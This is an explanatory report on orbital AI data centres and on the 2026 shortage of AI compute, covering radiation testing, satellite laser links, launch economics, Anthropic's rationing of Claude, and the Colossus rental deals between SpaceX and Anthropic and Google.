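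Google's team tested both effects by running one of its Trillium TPUs, with its server, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The team expects a chip in a sun-synchronous orbit, shielded by about a centimetre of aluminium, to absorb 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad. The accumulated dose caused no permanent failures, even at 15,000 rad, the highest level tested. Damage from accumulated radiation therefore looks manageable, at least for this chip.

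Flipped bits are more troublesome. The TPU made about one silent error, a wrong result with no warning, for every 17 rad, which would mean about nine a year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip answering one query a second would give roughly one bad answer in three million, which they consider probably acceptable.

Silent errors are a bigger problem in training. At the same rate, 10,000 chips working on one model would produce about ten an hour, and because the chips keep combining their results, a bad number from one can spread to the whole model. Many flipped bits would have no important effect, and training software on Earth already has to cope with some, but the Google team leaves the effect on training to further study. The team's test beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier nuclei that can do more damage.

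Engineers have several defences. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data to find and repair mistakes. It would not have caught most of the silent errors in Google's test, which arose in the processor's logic and the small memory built into it. Spacecraft often use lockstep processing, in which two chips do every calculation and compare their answers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This catches far more errors, but it uses two scarce chips to do the work of one. Thicker shielding also helps but adds launch weight.

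### Links between satellites and to the ground

The chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly. In Google's data centres, each TPU has a connection of hundreds of gigabits per second to its neighbours. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second in total. Google's team wants each link to carry about 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) per second, and proposes to reach that rate with the optical equipment that data centres already use, which sends many colours of light down one beam.

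That equipment needs a strong signal. Google's design needs about 240 microwatts of light at the receiver, 150 times the 1.6 microwatts that a typical satellite link delivers over 5,000 kilometres. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power received falls with the square of the distance. The satellites must be about 12 times closer together (the square root of 150), or roughly 400 kilometres apart. The team puts the limit at about 300 kilometres. At much shorter distances, several narrow beams can share one 10-centimetre telescope, with four at 1.25 kilometres and sixteen at 320 metres.

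This is why Suncatcher's satellites would fly so close together. The paper's example has 81 of them within a circle of one kilometre radius, 650 kilometres up, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Each satellite follows a slightly different ellipse but takes the same time to go round the Earth, so the group stretches, turns and comes back to its original shape without needing engines to hold the satellites in place. Earth's bulge gradually pulls the pattern apart, but in the paper's simulation, a small change to the ellipses reduced that drift to less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre from the centre, which takes little fuel to correct.

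The evidence for the links is thinner than the evidence on radiation. In a laboratory, the team sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap with off-the-shelf parts. The test fell well short of 10 terabits per second and did not involve aiming at a moving satellite. No operator has flown a constellation this large in such a tight formation, and a satellite that lost control 100 metres from its neighbours would endanger all of them.

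SpaceX's plan is less demanding. Musk expects each AI1 satellite to have about one terabit per second of laser capacity. If its 72 chips each had the connections of a TPU on the ground, together they would need well over ten terabits per second. The example layout puts as many as 11,539 satellites in a single ring, about four kilometres apart, which by Google's calculations is close enough for links of 10 terabits per second. SpaceX would have to fit better lasers to reach that speed.

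An AI1 satellite would send its results by laser to the Starlink satellites, which would relay them and then transmit them by radio to a ground station. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* describes the same route, with the AI1 satellites also able to relay results to one another. The AI1 satellites' own radios would serve mainly as a backup and for control. SpaceX already has the Starlink satellites in orbit, which gives it a considerable advantage over a company starting from nothing.

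Musk puts the delay between satellite and ground at about 3 milliseconds. That is right for a satellite directly overhead, but a satellite in low orbit stays above any one ground station for only five to seven minutes. Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying the signal adds 30 to 80 milliseconds each way when the satellite is on the far side of the world from its user. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to finish its answer would hardly notice the added delay.

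### Repair and replacement

On the ground, 3% to 6% of the GPUs in a cluster fail each year in ways that need a technician, according to Nishball and colleagues. A satellite with 72 GPUs and the same failure rate would lose 10 to 19 of them in five years. The actual number could be lower because a design for space can omit some of the cables and connectors that come loose on Earth, or higher because a launch shakes everything on board.

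No technician is available to replace failed chips in orbit, so the simplest solution is to launch spares. Spare chips do not help when a shared part fails. A broken pump, for example, could overheat the whole computer. AI1 therefore has duplicate cooling loops and shielding against tiny meteoroids that could puncture them.

A data centre building on the ground lasts about 15 years, and during that time its owner can replace the chips several times while keeping the power supply and cooling. An orbital data centre lasts about five years, and when its chips are out of date, its owner loses the solar panels and radiator too.

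### Which work suits orbit

Inference suits orbit best, because a satellite that can hold a whole model can answer each query alone, with very little data going up or down. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so a one-terabit-per-second link could carry about 20 million a second. Loading a new model is also practical, since one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 40 seconds over a 200-gigabit-per-second link, the speed a NASA experiment reached between orbit and the ground. Producing synthetic data to train other models should also work well, because each piece is independent and nobody is waiting for it.

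Processing satellite images is another natural use for data centres in orbit, since the images are already there and satellites collect more than they can analyse or easily send down. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that some satellites already run small AI models to detect clouds and plan their own work. This market is useful but tiny compared with AI labs' demand for compute.

Training a frontier model is the workload least suited to orbit because it needs tens of thousands of chips in constant contact for weeks, which makes the slow links, silent errors and lack of repairs much more serious. A single satellite can train only a small model. Google's design places satellites in close formation to try to overcome this problem. SpaceX's first satellites do not appear to address it, and NVIDIA, which is designing their computer, mentions inference and Earth observation as the uses.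 Labs could use orbit for some of the work of serving users, which would free chips on the ground for training.

### The price of a launch

Google's team estimated that data centres in orbit might begin to make sense at a launch price of $200 per kilogram. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms, has about 28 kilowatts of solar power and lasts five years. At that price, launching it costs about $810 per kilowatt for each year of service. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. Launching AI1 would cost about $570 per kilowatt per year, based on SpaceX's own figure for its weight, if it also lasts five years.

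The comparison includes only the cost of launching a power supply and the cost of buying electricity. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, the need for spare chips and the satellite's short life. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say they have not done a full economic analysis. A launch price of $200 would remove one obstacle to orbital computing without making it cheaper overall. In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis still put the total cost at several times that of computing on the ground.

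The team expects launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. At that rate, going from $1,800 per kilogram with the Falcon Heavy rocket to $200 would take almost ten doublings. SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, or make about 180 flights a year for ten years with Starship, the much larger rocket it is developing. With 70% fewer flights, the price would still fall to about $300.

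Starship could also lower launch costs sooner. The team estimates that a launch will cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram or less if the company reuses each part ten times, though customers would pay more. In June 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had not yet achieved full reuse and hoped to do so later that year.

### The first satellites and SpaceX's rivals

Starcloud was the first of these companies to fly a powerful AI chip. In November 2025 it launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100, which it used to run Google's Gemma model and to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The flight showed that a modern GPU can work in orbit, but it did not test cooling at AI1's scale, because an H100 draws at most about 700 watts. In March 2026 Starcloud raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion.

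When Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025, it said it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit. Google plans to use them to test how TPUs behave in space and whether the optical links between satellites work. With only two satellites, Google can answer some of the questions the laboratory test left open, but not whether 81 satellites will fly safely together.

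By the end of 2025, Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, had been working on orbital data centres for more than a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept (2026). In March 2026 it applied to fly up to 51,600 of them under the name Project Sunrise. Earlier that month it had commented on SpaceX's own application. According to SpaceX's reply, Blue Origin accepted that several operators could share low orbits, but wanted the licence to state that SpaceX had no right to particular orbits.

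China started earlier, with smaller computers. In May 2025 Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the company ADA Space launched the first 12 of 2,800 planned satellites in their Three-Body Computing Constellation. Together the 12 can perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second, roughly as many as two or three H100s if both figures count the same kind of simple operation. They mainly process data from satellites. In January 2026 CASC, China's main state-owned space contractor, announced plans for gigawatt-scale orbital computing within five years.

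Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called orbital data centres "ridiculous" in early 2026. Altman competes with Musk, and most of the people promoting the idea sell rockets, satellites or chips, so both sides' confidence is weak evidence.

### SpaceX's application and the purchase of xAI

SpaceX's plans are far larger than anyone else's. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to one million orbital data centres at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. At AI1's average load, a million would provide 120 GW of computing, twelve times OpenAI's original target for Stargate.

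The one million satellites in SpaceX's application are a maximum. The FCC normally requires a company to launch its satellites by set deadlines and to post a bond that it can lose if it misses them. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX asked for exemptions from both rules, which would reduce the financial penalty for launching fewer satellites.

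In February, days after applying, SpaceX acquired xAI. Musk, who controlled both companies, said the merger would create a vertically integrated innovation engine "on and off Earth", as Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) reported. Orbital computing was one of the stated reasons. The deal gave SpaceX the two Colossus data centres, a lab that could use its satellites, and engineers who knew how AI chips behave under load.

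In its filing for a stock market listing in May, SpaceX said it aimed eventually to launch 100 GW of computing a year. At 70 kilowatts per ton, that much hardware would weigh about 1.4 million tons. Musk said the company was launching around 2,500 tons a year and predicted it would launch a million a year within about three years, a 400-fold increase.

### AI1 and its computer

SpaceX presented its AI1 satellite in June 2026, days before the company's shares began trading. Musk called it "a rack of compute in space". SpaceX sized it to match a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, which draws about 140 kilowatts at its peak. The company would need just over 3,000 satellites to provide the 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic was renting at Colossus 1, although newer chips would do more work.

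SpaceX says AI1 can carry any company's chips. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that SpaceX had chosen Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next design, for the first generation. On 1 December the two companies presented the finished concept for Kyber Galaxy, a computer they had designed together. It connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct the GPUs, and is a third of the normal size (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*).

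Nvidia's computer for the AI1 satellite weighs about half a tonne, roughly a quarter of the satellite's weight, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026). It has no cables, uses materials that do not give off gas in a vacuum, and can recover from bit flips caused by radiation. Nvidia also intends the design as a model for other companies' satellites. SpaceX plans to launch two prototype AI1 satellites in early 2027, which should provide the first measurements of a radiator and computer of this size working together in orbit.

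## Early 2026: demand outgrows the available capacity

AI labs ran short of compute in early 2026, and satellites could not relieve the shortage. Businesses had adopted AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps, much faster than the labs had planned for. The effects were clearest at Anthropic. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April, according to Anthropic (2026). The number of businesses spending over $1 million a year with the company doubled in less than two months, to more than 1,000.

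Much of this growth came from Claude Code, the programming agent. By February, its revenue run rate had passed $2.5 billion and its weekly users had doubled since 1 January, VentureBeat reported. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* adds that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, a similar agent for office work, surprised the company.

### What the 80-fold figure measures

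On 6 May Dario Amodei told Anthropic's developer conference that the company had planned for growth of up to tenfold. Instead, he said, revenue and usage grew in the first quarter at an annualised rate of "80x". People often misquote this figure. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, presents it as growth over three months. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him correctly but also reproduces a summary that describes the figure as year-on-year growth.

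An annualised rate is the growth that would result if four quarters in a row matched the one just past. If revenue grows by a factor g in one quarter, then

g⁴ = 80, so g ≈ 3.

Anthropic's run rate therefore roughly tripled in three months, from $9 billion to about $27 billion. The latter figure is between the run rates VentureBeat gives for March ($19 billion) and April ($30 billion).

Anthropic's run rate at the end of March was about 70% higher than its forecast implied. Tenfold annual growth means growing by a factor of about 1.8 each quarter, which would have taken the run rate to $16 billion by then. VentureBeat wrote that growth had beaten the company's forecasts by a factor of eight, but that would be true only if the pace had lasted all year. The smaller miss was still serious for a company that needs many months to add chips on a large scale.

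OpenAI has argued internally that Anthropic's $30 billion is about $8 billion too high, because it includes the cut that Amazon and Google take from sales through their clouds. This matters for comparing the two labs, but it makes little difference to Anthropic's growth rate if Anthropic counted the same way at both dates and the share of its sales made through those clouds stayed about the same. Revenue is also a rough guide to compute, because free users take up chips and pay nothing, while a business that pays list prices brings in far more per chip than a heavy user on a subscription.

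Planning for tenfold growth was reasonable, because Anthropic's run rate had risen from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, and then ninefold in 2025. A lab that bought enough capacity for 80-fold growth but grew only tenfold would have to pay for eight times the capacity it needed. Anthropic was also a more cautious buyer than OpenAI. A person who had worked at several frontier labs told Axios that Anthropic emphasised efficiency, while OpenAI assumed that Sam Altman could always raise more money for compute (*The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026).

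### Why coding agents use so much compute

A chatbot user types a question, reads the answer and thinks before asking another. The exchange may total 1,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. By contrast, a coding agent reads a project's files, plans a change, makes it, runs the program, looks at the errors and tries again. At each step, the model needs everything that has happened so far.

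Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. The model's input grows from 20,000 tokens at the first step to 118,000 at the last. The inputs for all 50 steps total 3.45 million tokens, as much as 3,450 short chats of 1,000 tokens each. Labs avoid most of the repeated work by storing intermediate results, so the chips may have to process only the 118,000 distinct tokens. That is still equivalent to more than 100 chats, and the stored results take up memory while the agent works.

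Agents also keep working without waiting for someone to read their output, so one person can run several at once or leave one working overnight. The Next Web (2026) estimated that running OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, for a full day would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Anthropic's most expensive individual subscription cost $200 a month.

That estimate describes an extreme user. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026) gives a more typical case, a programmer who uses agents fairly heavily but not around the clock. Willison's use of Claude Code over 30 days would have cost $1,199.79 at developer prices, or about $40 a day, but the plan cost $100 a month. Use of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, would have cost $980.37 at OpenAI's developer prices, also on a $100 plan. The labs' own costs are lower than their list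 prices, but a flat fee gave heavy users little reason to limit their use.

### How Anthropic rationed Claude

Anthropic first tried to move demand to quieter hours. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled usage allowances outside the weekday peak, which Anthropic (2026) defined as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. New York time, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon. A lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour, even if some of them sit idle at night.

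The incentive was not enough. On 26 March, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar announced on X that users would use up their five-hour session allowance faster than before during peak hours. The change applied to the free, Pro and Max plans, and weekly allowances stayed the same. Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). Pro subscribers were affected most. Only about 2% of those on the largest Max plan would notice, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

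A week later Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw and similar outside tools on their flat-rate plans. They could still use Claude with these tools by paying per token. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that the company's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that it was giving priority to customers of its own products. Capacity was probably not the only motive. The change also gave Anthropic more control over its margins, as Axios noted, and favoured Claude Code over competing tools. OpenClaw's creator, whom OpenAI had hired, tried to talk Anthropic out of the change.

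The shortage is a weaker explanation for the new business prices. In August 2025, Anthropic said its Enterprise seats included enough usage for a typical working day. Under the current terms, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee includes no usage, and customers pay the developer price for every token. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) presents new enterprise pricing as a response to strained capacity, but an Anthropic spokesperson dated the switch to November 2025, before the surge. Many customers learned of it only when they renewed.

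OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April. Willison thinks both companies had found a product that businesses would pay a lot for. That seems to explain why they charged more, but charging by the token also helped with the shortage by discouraging waste. List prices rose too. OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for the model before it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as its predecessor.

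On 20 April Anthropic acknowledged that growth had put "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure and had made Claude less reliable for individual and Team subscribers, especially at peak hours. In late April the company traced several weeks of poor performance in Claude Code to three software bugs, the first dating from 4 March, that its internal tests had missed. The bugs explained at least part of the decline that users had blamed on Anthropic quietly giving them a worse model to save chips. The peak-hour restriction on Claude Code lasted until 6 May, when Anthropic announced that it would rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

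### Shortages at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a December 2025 video that the company had taken computing power from research teams to keep up with requests for images in ChatGPT. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", Inc. reported.

In March 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, six months after launch. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had told staff that OpenAI was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly already moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business users (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*).

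Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) put Sora's running costs at about $1 million a day. If all of that went on chips at an assumed $3 an hour each, Sora was using about 14,000 chips, a small fraction of the number Anthropic would soon rent at Colossus 1. Sora had also lost more than half its daily users since its peak, so OpenAI had reasons to close it even without a compute shortage.

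OpenAI described its position quite differently to investors, presenting its computing capacity as an advantage over Anthropic in a mid-April letter. Two weeks later, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, responded to reports of missed internal targets by describing "a vertical wall of demand", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). In June, Friar said that "in 26 we still won't have enough compute", according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. These statements are compatible, since OpenAI could have had more compute than Anthropic and still not had enough. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when it made them, and unmet demand makes a company more attractive to investors.

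In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 29 April, an analyst asked how Google divides capacity when there is not enough. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said the company starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, then works from long-range plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud business. As a result, cloud customers had less capacity than they wanted, and Pichai acknowledged that cloud revenue would have been higher without the shortage.

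Google Cloud's revenue still grew 63% in a year, to $20 billion for the quarter. Its backlog, the value of contracts signed but not yet fulfilled, nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion. Google expected to turn just over half of this into revenue within two years. That is an average of more than $115 billion a year from existing contracts alone, compared with Google Cloud's sales rate at the time of $80 billion a year.

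Google designs its own chips and could spend far more than any independent lab, but it could not end its capacity shortage quickly by spending more. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that by October Google expected to invest $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026) records that Google still could not meet all demand in the third quarter and had begun to use other companies' capacity.

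### What held back supply

AI chips take about 16 weeks to make, so a lab that anticipated the surge and ordered at the end of March could not have received its chips before late July, even if TSMC had a free production slot. TSMC had few free slots, and packaging was still in short supply in July. In December, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, was still asking for more wafers.

Memory was at least as scarce. The market research firm IDC estimated, in a figure reported in December 2026, that AI takes about half of the available memory capacity. Makers of phones and computers have to compete for the rest. A memory factory that a manufacturer approved in response to demand in spring 2026 would not open until 2028.

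Waits are longest for power. At the lead times the IEA reports, a gas turbine ordered in spring 2026 would arrive in about 2031, and a new grid connection could take until 2036 in the slowest places. Some developers can avoid these waits by generating power on site, as xAI did in Memphis, but there is no similar workaround for memory. Waits for power still delay other projects, as Oracle's notice to its New Mexico developer shows.

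Construction labour is a constraint that takes longer to ease. Data centres need large numbers of electricians, and an American apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. A developer can attract workers from other projects by offering higher wages, but this doesn't increase the total number of workers.

Local opposition can stop a project, as when Lordstown banned further data centres. People near proposed sites object to noise, pollution and the risk of higher electricity bills. Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in consumer electricity prices that its American data centres cause. The promise addresses a fair complaint but will be hard to apply, because a utility's prices rise for many reasons at once and someone has to decide how much of the increase one customer caused.

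Analysts disagree about which of these limits is tightest. Epoch AI names memory as the main bottleneck since early 2025. SemiAnalysis argues that by June 2026 chip production as a whole had overtaken power as the main constraint. TSMC's chairman pointed to packaging, and the IEA gives more weight than the others to the grid. Part of the disagreement is about timing. The supply of chips and their memory limits how much capacity the industry can add in 2026 and 2027. Memory is most likely to be the tightest limit at the end of 2026, and the IEA expects it to stay short until at least the end of 2027. Power matters more for sites due at the end of the decade, though it already limits where companies can build. Even if memory and chip production catch up in 2028, the waits for turbines and grid connections will remain.

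### The April agreements

Anthropic responded to the surge with two large contracts in two weeks. The first, with Google and Broadcom, gives it TPUs from 2027. Anthropic's announcement on 6 April gave the capacity only as "multiple gigawatts". According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, Broadcom told investors that it would supply about 3.5 GW, on top of the 1 GW already due in 2026 under the October 2025 agreement. By May Anthropic was describing the new agreement as 5 GW. The figures may differ because Broadcom's covers only what Broadcom itself will supply.

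Anthropic announced the second contract, with Amazon, on 20 April. It committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 GW of capacity, mostly using Trainium chips. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, invested another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more. Anthropic was by then using over a million Trainium2 chips.

Anthropic's $100 billion commitment looks too small for 5 GW of capacity. It works out to $20 billion per gigawatt, only 40% to 50% of the $40 billion to $50 billion that the IEA estimates it costs to build and equip a gigawatt, excluding electricity. Amazon says its own chips are much cheaper, which could explain some of the gap. A likelier explanation is that $100 billion is the least Anthropic will spend and 5 GW is the most it will receive, so it will probably pay a good deal more if it takes all of the capacity.

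The contracts totalled up to 10 GW, but less than a tenth was due in 2026. Amazon was to provide a meaningful amount within three months and nearly 1 GW by the end of the year. Google and Broadcom's share would start arriving in 2027. Anthropic's earlier agreements did little to fill the gap because most of that capacity was also not due until late 2026 or early 2027. Its revenue had just tripled in one quarter, and it was turning away paid work.

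For a lab in that position, chips that are already running are worth more than identical chips a year later. The lab can earn money from them from the first month and keep customers who might otherwise leave for good. Willison notes that large companies tend to sign up for a year at a time, so a business that chose Codex in April because Claude was overloaded might not reconsider until the following spring. A lab could therefore pay well above the usual rate for a year or two and still be better off, as long as it could find someone with a large data centre that was running and had spare capacity. SpaceX had such a data centre in Colossus 1, which Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, explained in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* had more capacity than the users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had ever needed.

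## May to November 2026: SpaceX rents data centres to rival labs

### Anthropic takes Colossus 1

Anthropic signed its first agreements with SpaceX on 3 May 2026, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, and announced the deal three days later. It rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected to have full use of it within the month. The site was already running, so SpaceX only had to move its own work elsewhere.

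The two companies were unlikely partners. xAI's Grok competes directly with Claude, and Musk had once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported.

On the day of the announcement, before it could have received all the chips, Anthropic loosened the limits on Claude Code and let developers send far more requests to its Opus models. It said the new capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers, whose peak-hour usage it had cut in March. Most of the chips would run inference for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Within weeks, the deal expanded beyond the site Anthropic had announced. The same report quotes Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, as saying the company would also add GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, at Colossus 2 during June.

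### The sentence about orbit

Anthropic also said in its announcement that it had "expressed interest in partnering with SpaceX to develop multiple gigawatts" of computing capacity in orbit. At the AI1 satellite's average load of 120 kilowatts, each gigawatt would take more than 8,300 satellites.

The sentence does not commit Anthropic to buying orbital capacity or SpaceX to reserving any. The announcement gives no price, date or number of satellites, and SpaceX may never build the capacity in which Anthropic expressed interest.

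No binding agreement for orbital computing appears to have followed by early December 2026. That autumn, Anthropic described its enlarged agreements with SpaceX as covering ordinary Nvidia-based capacity until 2029. SpaceX had not yet launched an AI1 satellite, and a lab would have little reason to sign a firm contract before the two prototypes fly in early 2027.

SpaceX could benefit from the sentence much sooner. Two weeks after the announcement, it published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. Orbital data centres were a large part of SpaceX's plans, and it could now point to a frontier lab as a possible customer. Anthropic badly needed the chips in Memphis and gave up nothing by expressing interest.

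In May, Google and SpaceX were discussing a more immediate project, the launch of Google's test satellites for Project Suncatcher, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). SpaceX would carry Google's hardware into orbit rather than rent out its own satellites. Google was also talking to other launch companies.

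### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

Anthropic had not given a price, but SpaceX did on 20 May, in the first public version of its prospectus. According to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totalled the payments and described the deal as expanded. A later version of the prospectus put the number of chips at about 325,000.

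According to the first version, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. In the final version, dated 12 June, SpaceX added that neither could give notice until an initial three months had passed, so the agreement could not end before early November 2026, about six months after the signing. Six months at the full fee would come to $7.5 billion, and the reduced fee in May and June lowered the total further. Anthropic had therefore firmly committed to no more than a sixth of the $45 billion in the headlines.

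On 28 May, Musk called the contract a "180 day lease" on X. This can be reconciled with the three-year term in the prospectus, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. In a later post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point". He added that the companies might renew at a higher or lower price, or might not renew at all.

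Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged the contract instead. On 29 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic could spend up to $84.5 billion on SpaceX's capacity through 2029. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters report, attributes the figure to a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The contract described in the draft had nearly doubled since June, and it grew again as the companies kept amending their agreements until October.

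By the time Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, the total had risen to as much as $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms the two companies published. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month, almost two and a half times the June fee. The companies now have at least two agreements, with non-cancellable periods that end in January and March 2027. After those periods, either company can still leave on 90 days' notice.

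| Source of the terms | Monthly fee at full capacity | Total, at most | Number of chips | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement, 6 May | — | — | Over 220,000 | — |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | About 325,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft prospectus, reported on 29 September | — | $84.5 billion | — | 90 days after notice, for most of the spending |
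| Anthropic's public prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | — | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May 2027 for another |

The binding commitment is still much smaller than the $120.5 billion total. If either company gives notice on both agreements as soon as it can, Anthropic will pay for four months of one and six months of the other, counting from December. That comes to between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion, or 10% to 15% of the total, depending on how the monthly fee is divided between the agreements.

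The end date may also have moved. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that if the agreements still ended in May 2029, Anthropic would spend $5.8 billion to $18.75 billion less than the maximum. Either the agreements run until the second half of 2029, or the "up to" figure is well above what Anthropic will spend.

As of June, SpaceX could have taken its chips back by early November. By October, it had agreed in the amendments to give up that right until the following spring, in return for a much larger fee. Musk was apparently less worried about needing the compute, at least for a few months.

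### Google

Google became the second large customer on 5 June, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and supporting processors, memory and other equipment. The fees total about $30.4 billion over the 33 months.

Some reports give the wrong start date for Google's payments. The Straits Times, which carried a Bloomberg story, gives October 2025, eight months before Google signed the contract. Hiru News' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact*, based on a Reuters story, correctly gives October 2026. The Straits Times' own total of about $30 billion fits the later date, because payments from October 2025 would have come to $41.4 billion.

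Google designs its own chips and sells cloud computing, but it also rented chips from SpaceX. A spokesperson called the contract "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly fast growth in demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for business agents. The rented chips let Google serve some of its waiting cloud customers while it built more capacity of its own.

Google also owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, and probably about 5% after SpaceX merged with xAI. Google executive Donald Harrison has sat on SpaceX's board since 2015. These ties make the contract weaker evidence of what an unconnected customer would pay, though a stake of that size gives Google little reason to spend $920 million a month just to help SpaceX.

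Google negotiated protection against late delivery. SpaceX had until 30 September to provide the chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If it still had not done so a month later, Google could cancel the contract or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. If the contract continues, neither company can give notice to end it before 2027. It could therefore end around the end of March 2027, by which time Google would have paid about $5.5 billion plus the reduced fees for the months before October.

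It is unclear whether SpaceX had all 110,000 chips running by the 30 September deadline. SpaceX reported no material change to the risks it had described for its cloud agreements, but its third-quarter report came out on 22 October, before the month's grace had expired. Google said it had begun using other companies' capacity in the third quarter, so SpaceX may have delivered at least some of the chips.

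### Reflection AI and Cursor

SpaceX has also rented capacity to Reflection AI, an American startup that develops AI models, so not all of SpaceX's customers are very large companies. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, lists Reflection AI among the customers but gives no price or number of chips.

SpaceX's relationship with Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, is closer to a merger than a rental. By June, Cursor and xAI were sharing computing resources and working together on coding, where xAI had fallen behind. SpaceX also held an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion if the purchase did not go ahead. SpaceX later signed a merger agreement, which was still pending in August. If the purchase goes through, Cursor's use of the chips will become a cost to SpaceX, so it makes little sense to count Cursor with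 Anthropic and Google as a source of rent.

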